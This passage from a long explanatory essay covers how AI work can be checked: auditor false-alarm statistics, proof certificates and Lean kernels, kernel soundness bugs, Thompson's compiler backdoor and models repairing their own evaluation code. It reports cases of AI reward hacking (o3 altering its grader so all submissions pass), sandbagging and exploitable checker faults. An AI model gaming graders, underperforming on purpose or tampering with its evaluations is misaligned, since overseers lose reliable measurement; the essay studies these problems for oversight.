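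An auditor can catch more misconduct if it is allowed more false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. This is good evidence that current models can recognise the kinds of misconduct in the collection.

### When misconduct is rare

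How far to believe an alarm depends on how common misconduct is. If π is the share of transcripts that contain misconduct, *d* the share of these that the auditor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

P(misconduct after an alarm) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

OpenAI's own tests give a plausible value for π. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would include 250 cases of misconduct. An auditor with the sandbagging figures would catch 200 of them and miss 50. It would also raise about 4,990 false alarms, so only one alarm in 26 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 865 hours to review them all.

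| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Chance of misconduct after an alarm | Chance of misconduct with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.25% | 3.9% | 0.05% |

The first row matters because many tests contain far more misconduct than ordinary use does. Redwood Research gave auditors research code that had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. If an auditor's alarms are almost always right in such a test, they may still be almost all false in a company's daily logs. When one transcript in 400 contains misconduct, an auditor that catches 80% of those transcripts would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% for half of its alarms to be real. Anthropic's automated reviewers flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, so their threshold must be at least that strict, and a stricter threshold misses more misconduct.

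Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second conclusion holds better for common misconduct than for rare misconduct. An investigator can estimate π by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total:

estimated π = (share of transcripts with an alarm − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

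When the true share is 0.25%, about 5.2% of transcripts raise an alarm, and nearly all of the alarms are false. If the real false-alarm rate is 5.2% but the investigator believes it is 5%, the estimated share is 0.52%, more than twice the true share. People can correct the estimate by reviewing a random sample of the alarms, as long as they can tell which ones are real.

### Misconduct that reviewers cannot recognise

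Human labels cover only the misconduct that reviewers noticed. If an agent cheated in a way they missed, its transcript is labeled as clean, and an auditor that spots the cheating is scored as raising a false alarm. For misconduct that reviewers had to find by reading, the detection rate therefore measures how well the auditor agrees with the reviewers.

Some of the cases were also easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 altered the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. Every auditor flagged it. Models that write down less of their reasoning, such as GPT-6 Astra, will leave auditors fewer such admissions to find.

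The sandbagging cases depend less on what reviewers noticed. Researchers typically produce them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its written reasoning, so they know the sabotage is there even if no reader can find it. But a model that sandbags when told to may leave different traces from one that does so unprompted, and nobody has a labelled collection of unprompted sandbagging that went unnoticed.

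Researchers could test how well an auditor's record predicts its performance on harder cases by varying the effort spent on labeling. They could have specialists spend days on transcripts that ordinary reviewers had passed after an hour, then check whether the auditor catches the misconduct that only the specialists found. Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison between judgments made in three minutes and answers from people with no time limit. If the auditor's detection rate fell steadily as the labels took longer to produce, a company would have reason to expect an even lower rate on transcripts that no specialist could settle, but it would have no labels for measuring that rate.

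## Certificates that can be checked without trusting their maker

An auditor's record matters because people have to take its verdicts on trust. They don't have to do that when a piece of work arrives with a certificate, which is evidence for a claim that meets three conditions:

1. Checking the evidence is cheap compared with establishing the claim from scratch.
2. The checker is simple enough that people can trust it on other grounds, for instance because they have read its code or can do its work by hand.
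3. No false claim has a certificate that the checker accepts.

The last condition is soundness. If *V* is the checker, *x* a claim and *w* a proposed certificate, it requires that

if *V*(*x*, *w*) = accept for any *w* at all, then *x* is true.

This covers every *w* that anyone could construct, including one designed to fool the checker, so it doesn't matter whether *w* came from an honest model, a scheming one or a lucky guess. The conditions don't require every true claim to have a certificate, so a model's failure to supply one doesn't show that its claim is false.

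The verifier regress arose because the engineer needed another verifier to justify trusting each one. With a certificate, she has to trust only the checker, and she can justify that by reading it or repeating its work, so the regress stops after one step for the certified claim. In the odds formula, P(pass if faulty) is 0 as long as the checker works as intended, so one pass establishes the claim, whereas a pass from a competent reviewing model only multiplied her odds by 9.5.

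### An example to check by hand

Suppose the engineer has six training jobs, A to F, and two clusters of machines. Six pairs of jobs would interfere with each other on the same cluster: AB, BC, CD, DE, EF and CF. In graph theory, the jobs are vertices and the conflicts are edges, and she wants to split the vertices into two groups with no edge inside either group. A model suggests putting A, C and E on one cluster and B, D and F on the other. She checks the six conflicts and finds that each is between jobs on different clusters. This split is called a two-colouring, and it certifies that the jobs can run on two clusters without interfering with each other.

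Then a colleague discovers that A and E interfere too, and the model's answer is now that no split works. The model may have stopped searching too soon. She could check all 32 splits of six jobs herself, but 60 jobs would have about 6 × 10¹⁷. The model also gives her a loop of conflicts, A–B–C–D–E–A. If A goes on the first cluster, B has to go on the second, C on the first, D on the second and E on the first, where it conflicts with A. Any loop with an odd number of conflicts fails in the same way, because the jobs around it have to alternate between clusters. These five conflicts therefore certify that no split exists, whatever the rest of the graph contains.

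Every graph has one of two certificates: a division of its vertices into two groups with no edge inside either group, or a loop with an odd number of edges. A simple procedure finds whichever one exists. It puts any vertex in group 1, its neighbours in group 2, their unplaced neighbours in group 1, and so on, starting again from a new vertex if some remain unreached. If no edge ends up inside a group, the groups are the certificate. If an edge joins two vertices in the same group, the procedure traces both vertices back along the paths that reached them until the paths meet. The lengths of these two paths are both even or both odd, so together with the extra edge they form an odd loop.

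### Programs that deliver certificates

In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) surveyed programs that output evidence of this kind with every answer. Some of the interest came from experience with LEDA, a software library that two of them had developed. An early version of its test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines gave the wrong answer for some graphs. The later version supplies a crossing-free layout with every yes, and a part of the graph that can't be drawn without a crossing with every no. A certifying program may still have bugs, but if one produces a wrong answer, the certificate fails and the user finds out. Because each answer has its own certificate, nobody has to show that the program is right in general.

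George Necula applied the idea to software from strangers in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). His method works as follows:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may write only to their own memory.
2. A stranger sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out, from the program's own instructions, what the proof has to establish.
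4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes it, and the computer runs the program only if it does.

Step 3 ties the proof to the program. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer fit, and if it does, the altered program still satisfies the policy. A company could treat its own coding model as the stranger, with the proof that no training example goes to two machines as the certificate.

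### Why some truths have short certificates

A Boolean formula combines variables that are each true or false. A model can certify that a formula can be made true by writing out values that make it true, and a program can check them by plugging them in. To certify that no values work, the model has to rule out all 2ⁿ assignments of the formula's *n* variables, and nobody knows how to do that with a short certificate for every formula.

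NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every correct yes has a short certificate, and co-NP contains those for which every correct no has a short certificate. A certificate is short if its length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The question about the two clusters is in both classes. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they do, then in any proof system, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of unsatisfiability.

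In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek worked out for which *n* the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. It can be done for *n* = 7,824, and the certificate, a suitable colouring, fits in less than a kilobyte. It can't be done for *n* = 7,825, and the certificate, a proof, took up roughly 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. Nobody could read the proof, but a program checked it. The checker for such a proof can be simple, but the check takes a lot of computation.

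Reviews of code and research have a similar asymmetry, because a confirmed flaw is a certificate that the work is faulty, but a review that finds no flaw doesn't certify that the work is sound. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike claims that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, and proposes that AI assistants point out flaws for people to confirm. He acknowledges that knowing when to trust the assistants is an open problem.

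### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Lean is the one most AI companies use for mathematics. A user states definitions and a theorem in Lean's formal language, then writes a proof or has a tool write one. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a comparatively small program that checks whether each step follows from the rules. Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel's work resembles the type checking that stops a programmer from adding a number to a piece of text. Errors outside the kernel, including those made by an AI model, can't make a false theorem pass. The kernel is software too, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof appear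 as checked.

A person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. She doesn't need to read the proof itself or any theorem used only as a step in it.

Anthropic's largest proof shows how much reading this saves. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An automatic comparison confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, the community's main library of formal mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote one line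 of the proof, the statement of the goal.

The agents also checked whether one another's intermediate statements were true, and caught several false ones early. Since this was AI checking AI, the agents could easily have all missed the same mistake. But that would only have wasted time, because the kernel would have rejected any proof that depended on a false step.

Formalising a whole textbook leaves people far more to read, because every definition and theorem has to match the original. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors.

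### AI-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle system solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with Lean proofs. By November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's researchers could repeat the Fermat formalisation in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math had also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof spans tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. Axiom said it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers along the way.

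Models can also produce proofs faster than people formalise them. OpenAI released attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which introduces a benchmark of 68 open problems, describes formalising a breakthrough as essentially a separate project. A proof may therefore lack a certificate only because nobody has formalised it.

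OpenAI's next batch of results did come with certificates, because the model wrote a Lean proof of each one after finding the solutions. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of that search at roughly $2,000. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect this because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas first.

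### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. It puts the share of results with complete Lean proofs at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

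Checking whether a result is true takes very different work in the two cases. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Another paper argues in 62 pages that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a mistake in either could undermine it.

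An error did spread in this way. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A kernel catches slips like a wrong sign, provided the formal proof follows the written one.

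Mathematicians' opinions of the results have largely followed this division. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the formalised results first. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof.

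Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. This would help readers who have to judge the unformalised proofs by their source, because it would show how often the model fails. The failure rate doesn't affect whether a formally proved theorem is true.

A Lean proof certifies the theorem, not the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. They asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the successful check as approval of the written proof would have been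 misled.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The same researchers found mismatches between the solution's paper and its Lean code. For example, a bound in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

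An announcement can also overstate what was proved. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous problem. After a group of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes. If he is right, the announcement is misleading even if the proof is valid.

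### Verified code and other work

Software has certificates too, though they have taken a lot of work to produce. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code. Simpler claims need less work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that Amazon's cloud service runs automatic solvers a billion times a day as part of the security controls on stored data. The solvers can run this often because they handle only questions in a simple logical language.

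AI is reducing the work that harder proofs require. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, but on only 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Proofs that models wrote in Lean a year later suggest that the 27% figure is now far too low. None of these tasks required the models to write the specification.

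How much a certificate can establish depends on what the AI has built:

| What the AI built | Certificate | Size | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution to a search problem | The solution itself | 81 digits for a sudoku | Whether a better solution exists |
| Formal proof | The proof, checked by a kernel | 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether the written paper is right |
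| Compiler, which turns source code into machine code | A proof that the machine code does what the source code does, for one program or for all | Grows with the program, or one large proof for the compiler | Whether the source code was right |
| Ordinary software | A proof that it meets its specification | About 23 lines per line of code for seL4 | Whatever the specification omits |
| Experimental result | None for the finding, though others can rerun the calculations | The data and the analysis code | Whether the measurements are genuine and would recur |
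| Research judgment | None | None | Whether the judgment is right |

The engineer's scoring code is ordinary software, but she has no specification of a good answer to prove it against. She could certify narrower claims, for instance that the code never gives a mark above the maximum or that adding blank lines never changes a mark.

### Verified results that nobody understands

Some mathematicians object that a certificate can establish a result without anyone understanding it. One of the 722 manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. It has a Lean proof, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the day after the release that no human seemed to have understood it yet. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found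 the paper impossible to read without AI help.

Even a certificate that people can check by hand may explain nothing. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and a brief calculation confirms it. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) report that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the result looked like a "massive miracle" when presented as a calculation, and wrote his own account to make sense of it. Tao has also said that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars, collaborations and new researchers than human ones did. Chuma and colleagues describe such results as verified yet rootless. They propose their own computer memory design as part of the remedy, but the problem they describe doesn't depend on that design.

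Someone who needs only the certified claim does not have to understand how it was reached. The engineer can run her jobs on two clusters without knowing how the model found the split, and she can use a proved theorem in a calculation if its conditions hold. She does need understanding to apply an idea from the proof elsewhere or to judge whether the claim was worth proving. If she asks a model to explain the proof, the explanation may be unfaithful, like any other model explanation. The certificate does not protect against that, although a bad explanation cannot make the theorem false.

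Understanding also matters when circumstances change. Suppose the proof that no training example goes to two machines assumes that no machine restarts during a run. After the company moves to cheaper machines that often restart, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. A model could write a new proof for these machines, but first someone has to notice that the old proof depended on that assumption.

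## What a certificate still leaves to trust

The assumption that no machine restarts is part of the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean what people take it to mean. When the engineer accepts a Lean proof that no training example goes to two machines, she relies on:

- the specification, because the formal statement has to express what she means by the claim;
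- the axioms, because if Lean's basic assumptions contradicted one another, every statement would have a proof, including the false ones;
- the kernel, which has to reject every faulty proof;
- the compiler, which has to turn the kernel's source code into a program that does what the code describes, and any libraries that program uses;
- the hardware, which has to run the program correctly;
- the link between the formal model and the world, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the cluster, and the real cluster has to behave as described.

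A certificate doesn't require readers to trust the AI model that wrote the proof. They still have to trust the axioms, kernel, compiler and hardware, but these can stay the same from one proof to the next, so work on securing them benefits every proof that uses them. The specification and how it corresponds to the real world are new with each claim, so someone has to check them each time.

### A fault that source code does not show

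The engineer could read the kernel's source code, but her computer runs an executable, the machine code that a compiler made from that source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can add a fault that no reading of source code reveals. Compilers are programs too, and developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson's attack uses this habit:

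1. The attacker adds two instructions to the compiler's source code. One makes the compiler insert a secret password whenever it compiles the program that logs users in. The other makes it insert both instructions whenever it compiles its own source code.
2. He compiles this altered source, which gives him a faulty executable.
3. He deletes both instructions from the source code, so that it looks innocent again.
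4. When anyone compiles the innocent source with the faulty executable, the executable puts both instructions back.

Every later version inherits the fault, even though the source code no longer contains it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes him as adding that such faults get harder to detect at lower levels, down to the microcode inside a processor. A compiler could in principle insert a similar fault into a proof checker, so that its kernel accepted one particular false theorem despite having flawless source code.

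David Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a defence he developed. The tester needs a compiler's source code *S*, a suspect executable *A*, and a second compiler *T* from a different origin. The makers of *A* say they produced it by compiling *S* with an earlier copy of the compiler.

1. She compiles *S* with *T*. The resulting executable, *B*₁, differs from *A* because the two compilers write machine code differently, but it should behave as *S* describes.
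2. She compiles *S* again, this time with *B*₁, and gets *B*₂.
3. She compares *B*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* has no hidden fault of Thompson's kind, then *A* and *B*₂ were both compiled from *S* by a program that behaves as *S* describes, so they should be identical. If *A* does have such a fault, *B*₂ won't, and the files will differ.

The method needs *T* to translate *S* faithfully. *T* may have other bugs, or even a hidden password of its own, provided they don't affect this compilation. But if *T* carries the same hidden fault as *A*, the files will match and the tester will wrongly clear *A*. The compiler must also always produce the same output from the same input. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

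### Kernel faults in 2026

Designers keep kernels small so that people can inspect them thoroughly. In the summer of 2026, several people found ways to corrupt Lean's compiler, although *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, calls it "an incorruptible referee" for models that learn by searching for proofs.

The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the official kernel lacked a check.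 Kiran Gopinathan reported the fault on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

Nanoda did have the missing check, but it accepted the disproof because of an unrelated fault, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the disproof needed a different fault in each kernel. But the second check would not have caught the disproof for anyone using a copy of nanoda from before the fix.

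Release notes from Lean (2026) list more repairs in August. The table compares four of the faults across the official kernel, nanoda and a third checker, Lean4Lean.

| Fault and month of repair | Official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check behind the Collatz "disproof", July | Accepted a false proof | Did not share the fault, but an older version had another | Shared the fault |
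| Wrong test for what counts as a proposition, August | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it too | Believed unaffected |
| Wrong reuse of earlier comparisons, August | Accepted false proofs | Rejected them | Not reported |
| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime, August | Vulnerable | Unaffected | Not reported |

The runtime is support software that every compiled Lean program needs, so the fault in the last row lay beneath the kernel. Lean's developers also stopped using old versions of an arithmetic library that could give wrong results. The fault that Trail of Bits reported in September was outside the kernel as well, in a function that cuts up text.

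Each fault in the table probably left at least one of the other checkers unaffected, but not always the same one. Lean4Lean shared the Collatz fault because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design. An additional kernel therefore helps more the more independently its developers worked, and the same is true of reviewing models.

Proving a checker correct can also reduce what people have to trust. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean, with Lean proofs that parts of it are correct. The proofs are partly circular because Lean checks them, and Gödel's theorems mean that Lean cannot fully escape this circularity by certifying itself. But the attempt was still worth making because it could fail, and in one place it did, exposing a soundness bug that the developers fixed.

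AI makes kernel faults more dangerous. People who write proofs by hand rarely come across one, and they have no reason to look. A model that earns a reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof could use a single fault to collect the reward for every theorem. In the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut. Two people have bet on whether this will happen with Lean. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, the one who expects it notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a deliberate search turned up all the faults the company reported. Lean's good record with human proofs is therefore limited evidence about proofs from a model trained with such a reward.

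Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. A person writes a file with the statement and leaves gaps for the proof. The model fills the gaps, and comparator checks the result against the original. According to Lean's notes on the repair, comparator protected users from a fault that Patrick Hulin found in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not protect them from the Collatz fault, so Lean's developers advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to use an up-to-date nanoda as well.

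### When the formal statement is wrong

Even a perfect proof-checking kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the engineer wants to ensure that no text goes to two machines, and her data contains the same text at positions 40 and 9,000. The model proves that no position goes to two machines. The proof is correct, but the two copies can still go to different machines.

Mathematicians made such mistakes long before computers. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler assumed that a solid has no holes or internal cavities, but he had no way to state this in 1750. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, *V* − *E* + *F* is 0, and for a cube with a cubical cavity it is 4. Mathematicians needed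 about a century of counterexamples to arrive at a definition that excludes both.

This problem also appears in AI-written formal work. In July 2025, a contributor to Lean Zulip (2025), a discussion forum for Lean users, found 32 errors in a supposed proof of the Collatz conjecture. One step required 2 to be at most 3/2. He thought it even worse than other AI-written proofs that "just stated a trivial definition". But the trivial proofs are more deceptive, because Lean accepts a trivial statement with an impressive name, while it rejects a file with errors. Woit's objection to the Yang–Mills announcement was also about what the theorem states.

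Comparator can't solve this, because it takes the person's statement as given. A second model could translate the formal statement back into English, but it may share the first model's misunderstanding. The engineer can do better by testing the specification on cases where she knows the answer. If she writes a small routine that sends one text to two machines, and the formal statement still holds for it, the statement is wrong.

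Errors can also occur when a formal model differs from the system it describes. Suppose the scoring code subtracts penalties from a total, and an AI model proves in Lean that no mark is ever negative. If the formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, the proof is trivial, because subtraction there stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The real code may use ordinary integers and return −2. Slides from Lean mention a real example from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whose data they include. The theory assumes that the noise can take any real value, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and Ilya Mironov showed that an attacker could exploit the difference.

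*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) looked for such failures in three verified systems that run across several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most arose where verified code interacted with unverified code whose behavior the proof had assumed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent test, which ran a verified version of zlib, a compression library, on many unusual inputs. The test found no faults in the verified code, but it exposed a memory fault in Lean's runtime and a failure in an unverified part that read the input.

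People may disagree about whether a specification error counts as a bug in verified code. In February 2026, the company Cryspen wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of its cryptographic library. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) responded by listing three bugs, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, so its account needs independent confirmation. Either way, code that exactly matches a wrong specification can still be unsafe.

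### Whether formal verification stops the regress

DeMillo and Lipton think the regress continues, because a formal verifier is also software that fallible people wrote. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. In a November 2026 preprint responding to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, they argue that to accept the formalised results, a reader must trust the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, Lean's kernel, the operating system and the compiler that built the kernel.

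A reader doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, and has to trust its translation only for the statement and its definitions, since a bad translation of the proof would fail the check. The reader does have to trust the other items on the list, and Thompson's argument applies to them. Checking the proof again with a kernel written in another language, built by another compiler and run on a different machine reduces the risk. A false theorem would then pass both checks only if each setup had a hidden fault that let it through.

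The preprint correctly reports that Lean's kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture and that nanoda failed to catch it. It attributes this to "shared architectural blind spots", but according to the release notes and de Moura's postmortem, the two kernels had unrelated faults. The blind-spot explanation better fits one of the August faults, which both kernels shared. DeMillo and Lipton also cite the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, but don't show that any of them had a Lean proof.

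They warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". If one false theorem entered a shared library, anyone could use it to prove any statement, and they argue that the volume of AI-written proofs would guarantee that most flaws go unnoticed. The first claim is logically correct, but the second is a guess, and AI models also helped people find several of the 2026 faults. Once developers have repaired a kernel, they can recheck every stored proof with it, and proofs that depended on the fault will fail.

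A small fixed base is also far easier to secure than an open-ended series of models. Anyone can attack the same kernel for years, and if it accepts a proof of a contradiction, it definitely has a fault. With a reviewing model, people may dispute whether a missed problem was really a problem, and the company may replace the model before they have measured how often it errs. For the proof itself, the regress therefore stops at software that is well tested but not infallible. DeMillo and Lipton are right to object to Lean's home page, which promises "absolute correctness".

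The argument about specifications is harder to answer. Nobody can secure specifications once and for all, because each claim needs its own, and one for a large AI system may be as hard to read as the code it describes.

### Test code that the tested model repairs

An evaluation of an AI model has a trusted base too. It includes the tasks, the code that presents them and collects and scores the answers, and the analysis used to draw a conclusion from the scores. Unlike a proof's author, a model that writes or repairs its own evaluation code is part of the trusted base.

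In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how its abilities were measured. Anthropic saw no significant risk in this case, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. That lack of evidence is less reassuring the more the search for such goals relied on code the model had repaired.

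Small choices in such code can greatly affect results. In one automated test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) as with Anthropic's standard one. A model with no hidden aims could therefore distort a result considerably by making an ordinary programming mistake.

Test code mattered less for one of Anthropic's main conclusions, that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Benchmarks were meant to rule out this ability, but the model had roughly reached the scores at which they no longer could. A fault that hid the model's abilities therefore could not have contributed much to the conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey, in which none of 16 employees thought the model could do the job.

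Anthropic also warned that teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was developing mitigations. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an outside critique, objects that the company had admitted the circularity without resolving it. Anthropic has since continued to use its own models to judge results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the evaluators of that later model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, people probably write little of the evaluation code.

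A company can test its evaluation code with answers that people wrote, as the engineer could test her scoring code. Suppose a fault in the code discards one correct solution in ten. A model that solves 70% of the tasks will score 63%, and a company that takes precautions at 65% will wrongly skip them. If a tester submits 100 solutions known to be correct, the faulty code has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of marking them all correct. The test would miss a fault that, like Thompson's, acts only in chosen circumstances, such as when a solution comes from the new model. The tester should therefore submit the solutions under the new model's name and in its usual format.

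A programmer could also write a second marking program without AI help and run both programs on the same saved answers. As with Wheeler's two compilers, a difference in the results shows that something is wrong, but a match is reassuring only if the programs are unlikely to share a fault. A company can keep a new model out of the trusted base for its own evaluation by finalizing the evaluation code before training the model and having people read every later change, though an earlier model may have written that code.

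## Which claims about trained neural networks can be certified

Even flawless evaluation code measures only how a model did on the tests people ran. A certificate for the model itself would cover inputs that nobody tried, but only some kinds of claim may allow one. People make four kinds of claim about a trained neural network: how its developers trained it, how it behaves near a given input, how accurate it is on a distribution of inputs, and what it will try to do in new situations. To be certified, a claim must be stated exactly enough to prove, and its certificate must be short enough for other people to check with little computation.

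| Claim about | Example | Exact statement? | Short certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company used this data and this scoring code | Yes | Yes, using cryptography, but producing one for a large model costs too much |
| Behaviour near an input | No slight change to this photograph changes its label | Yes | Always for a violation, but not always when there is none |
| Accuracy on a distribution | The network finds the largest of four random numbers at least 95% of the time | Only if the distribution and the right answers have exact definitions | For some small networks that people understand well |
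| Aims in new situations | The model will never try to sabotage research | No | No |

### Proving that a computation ran as stated

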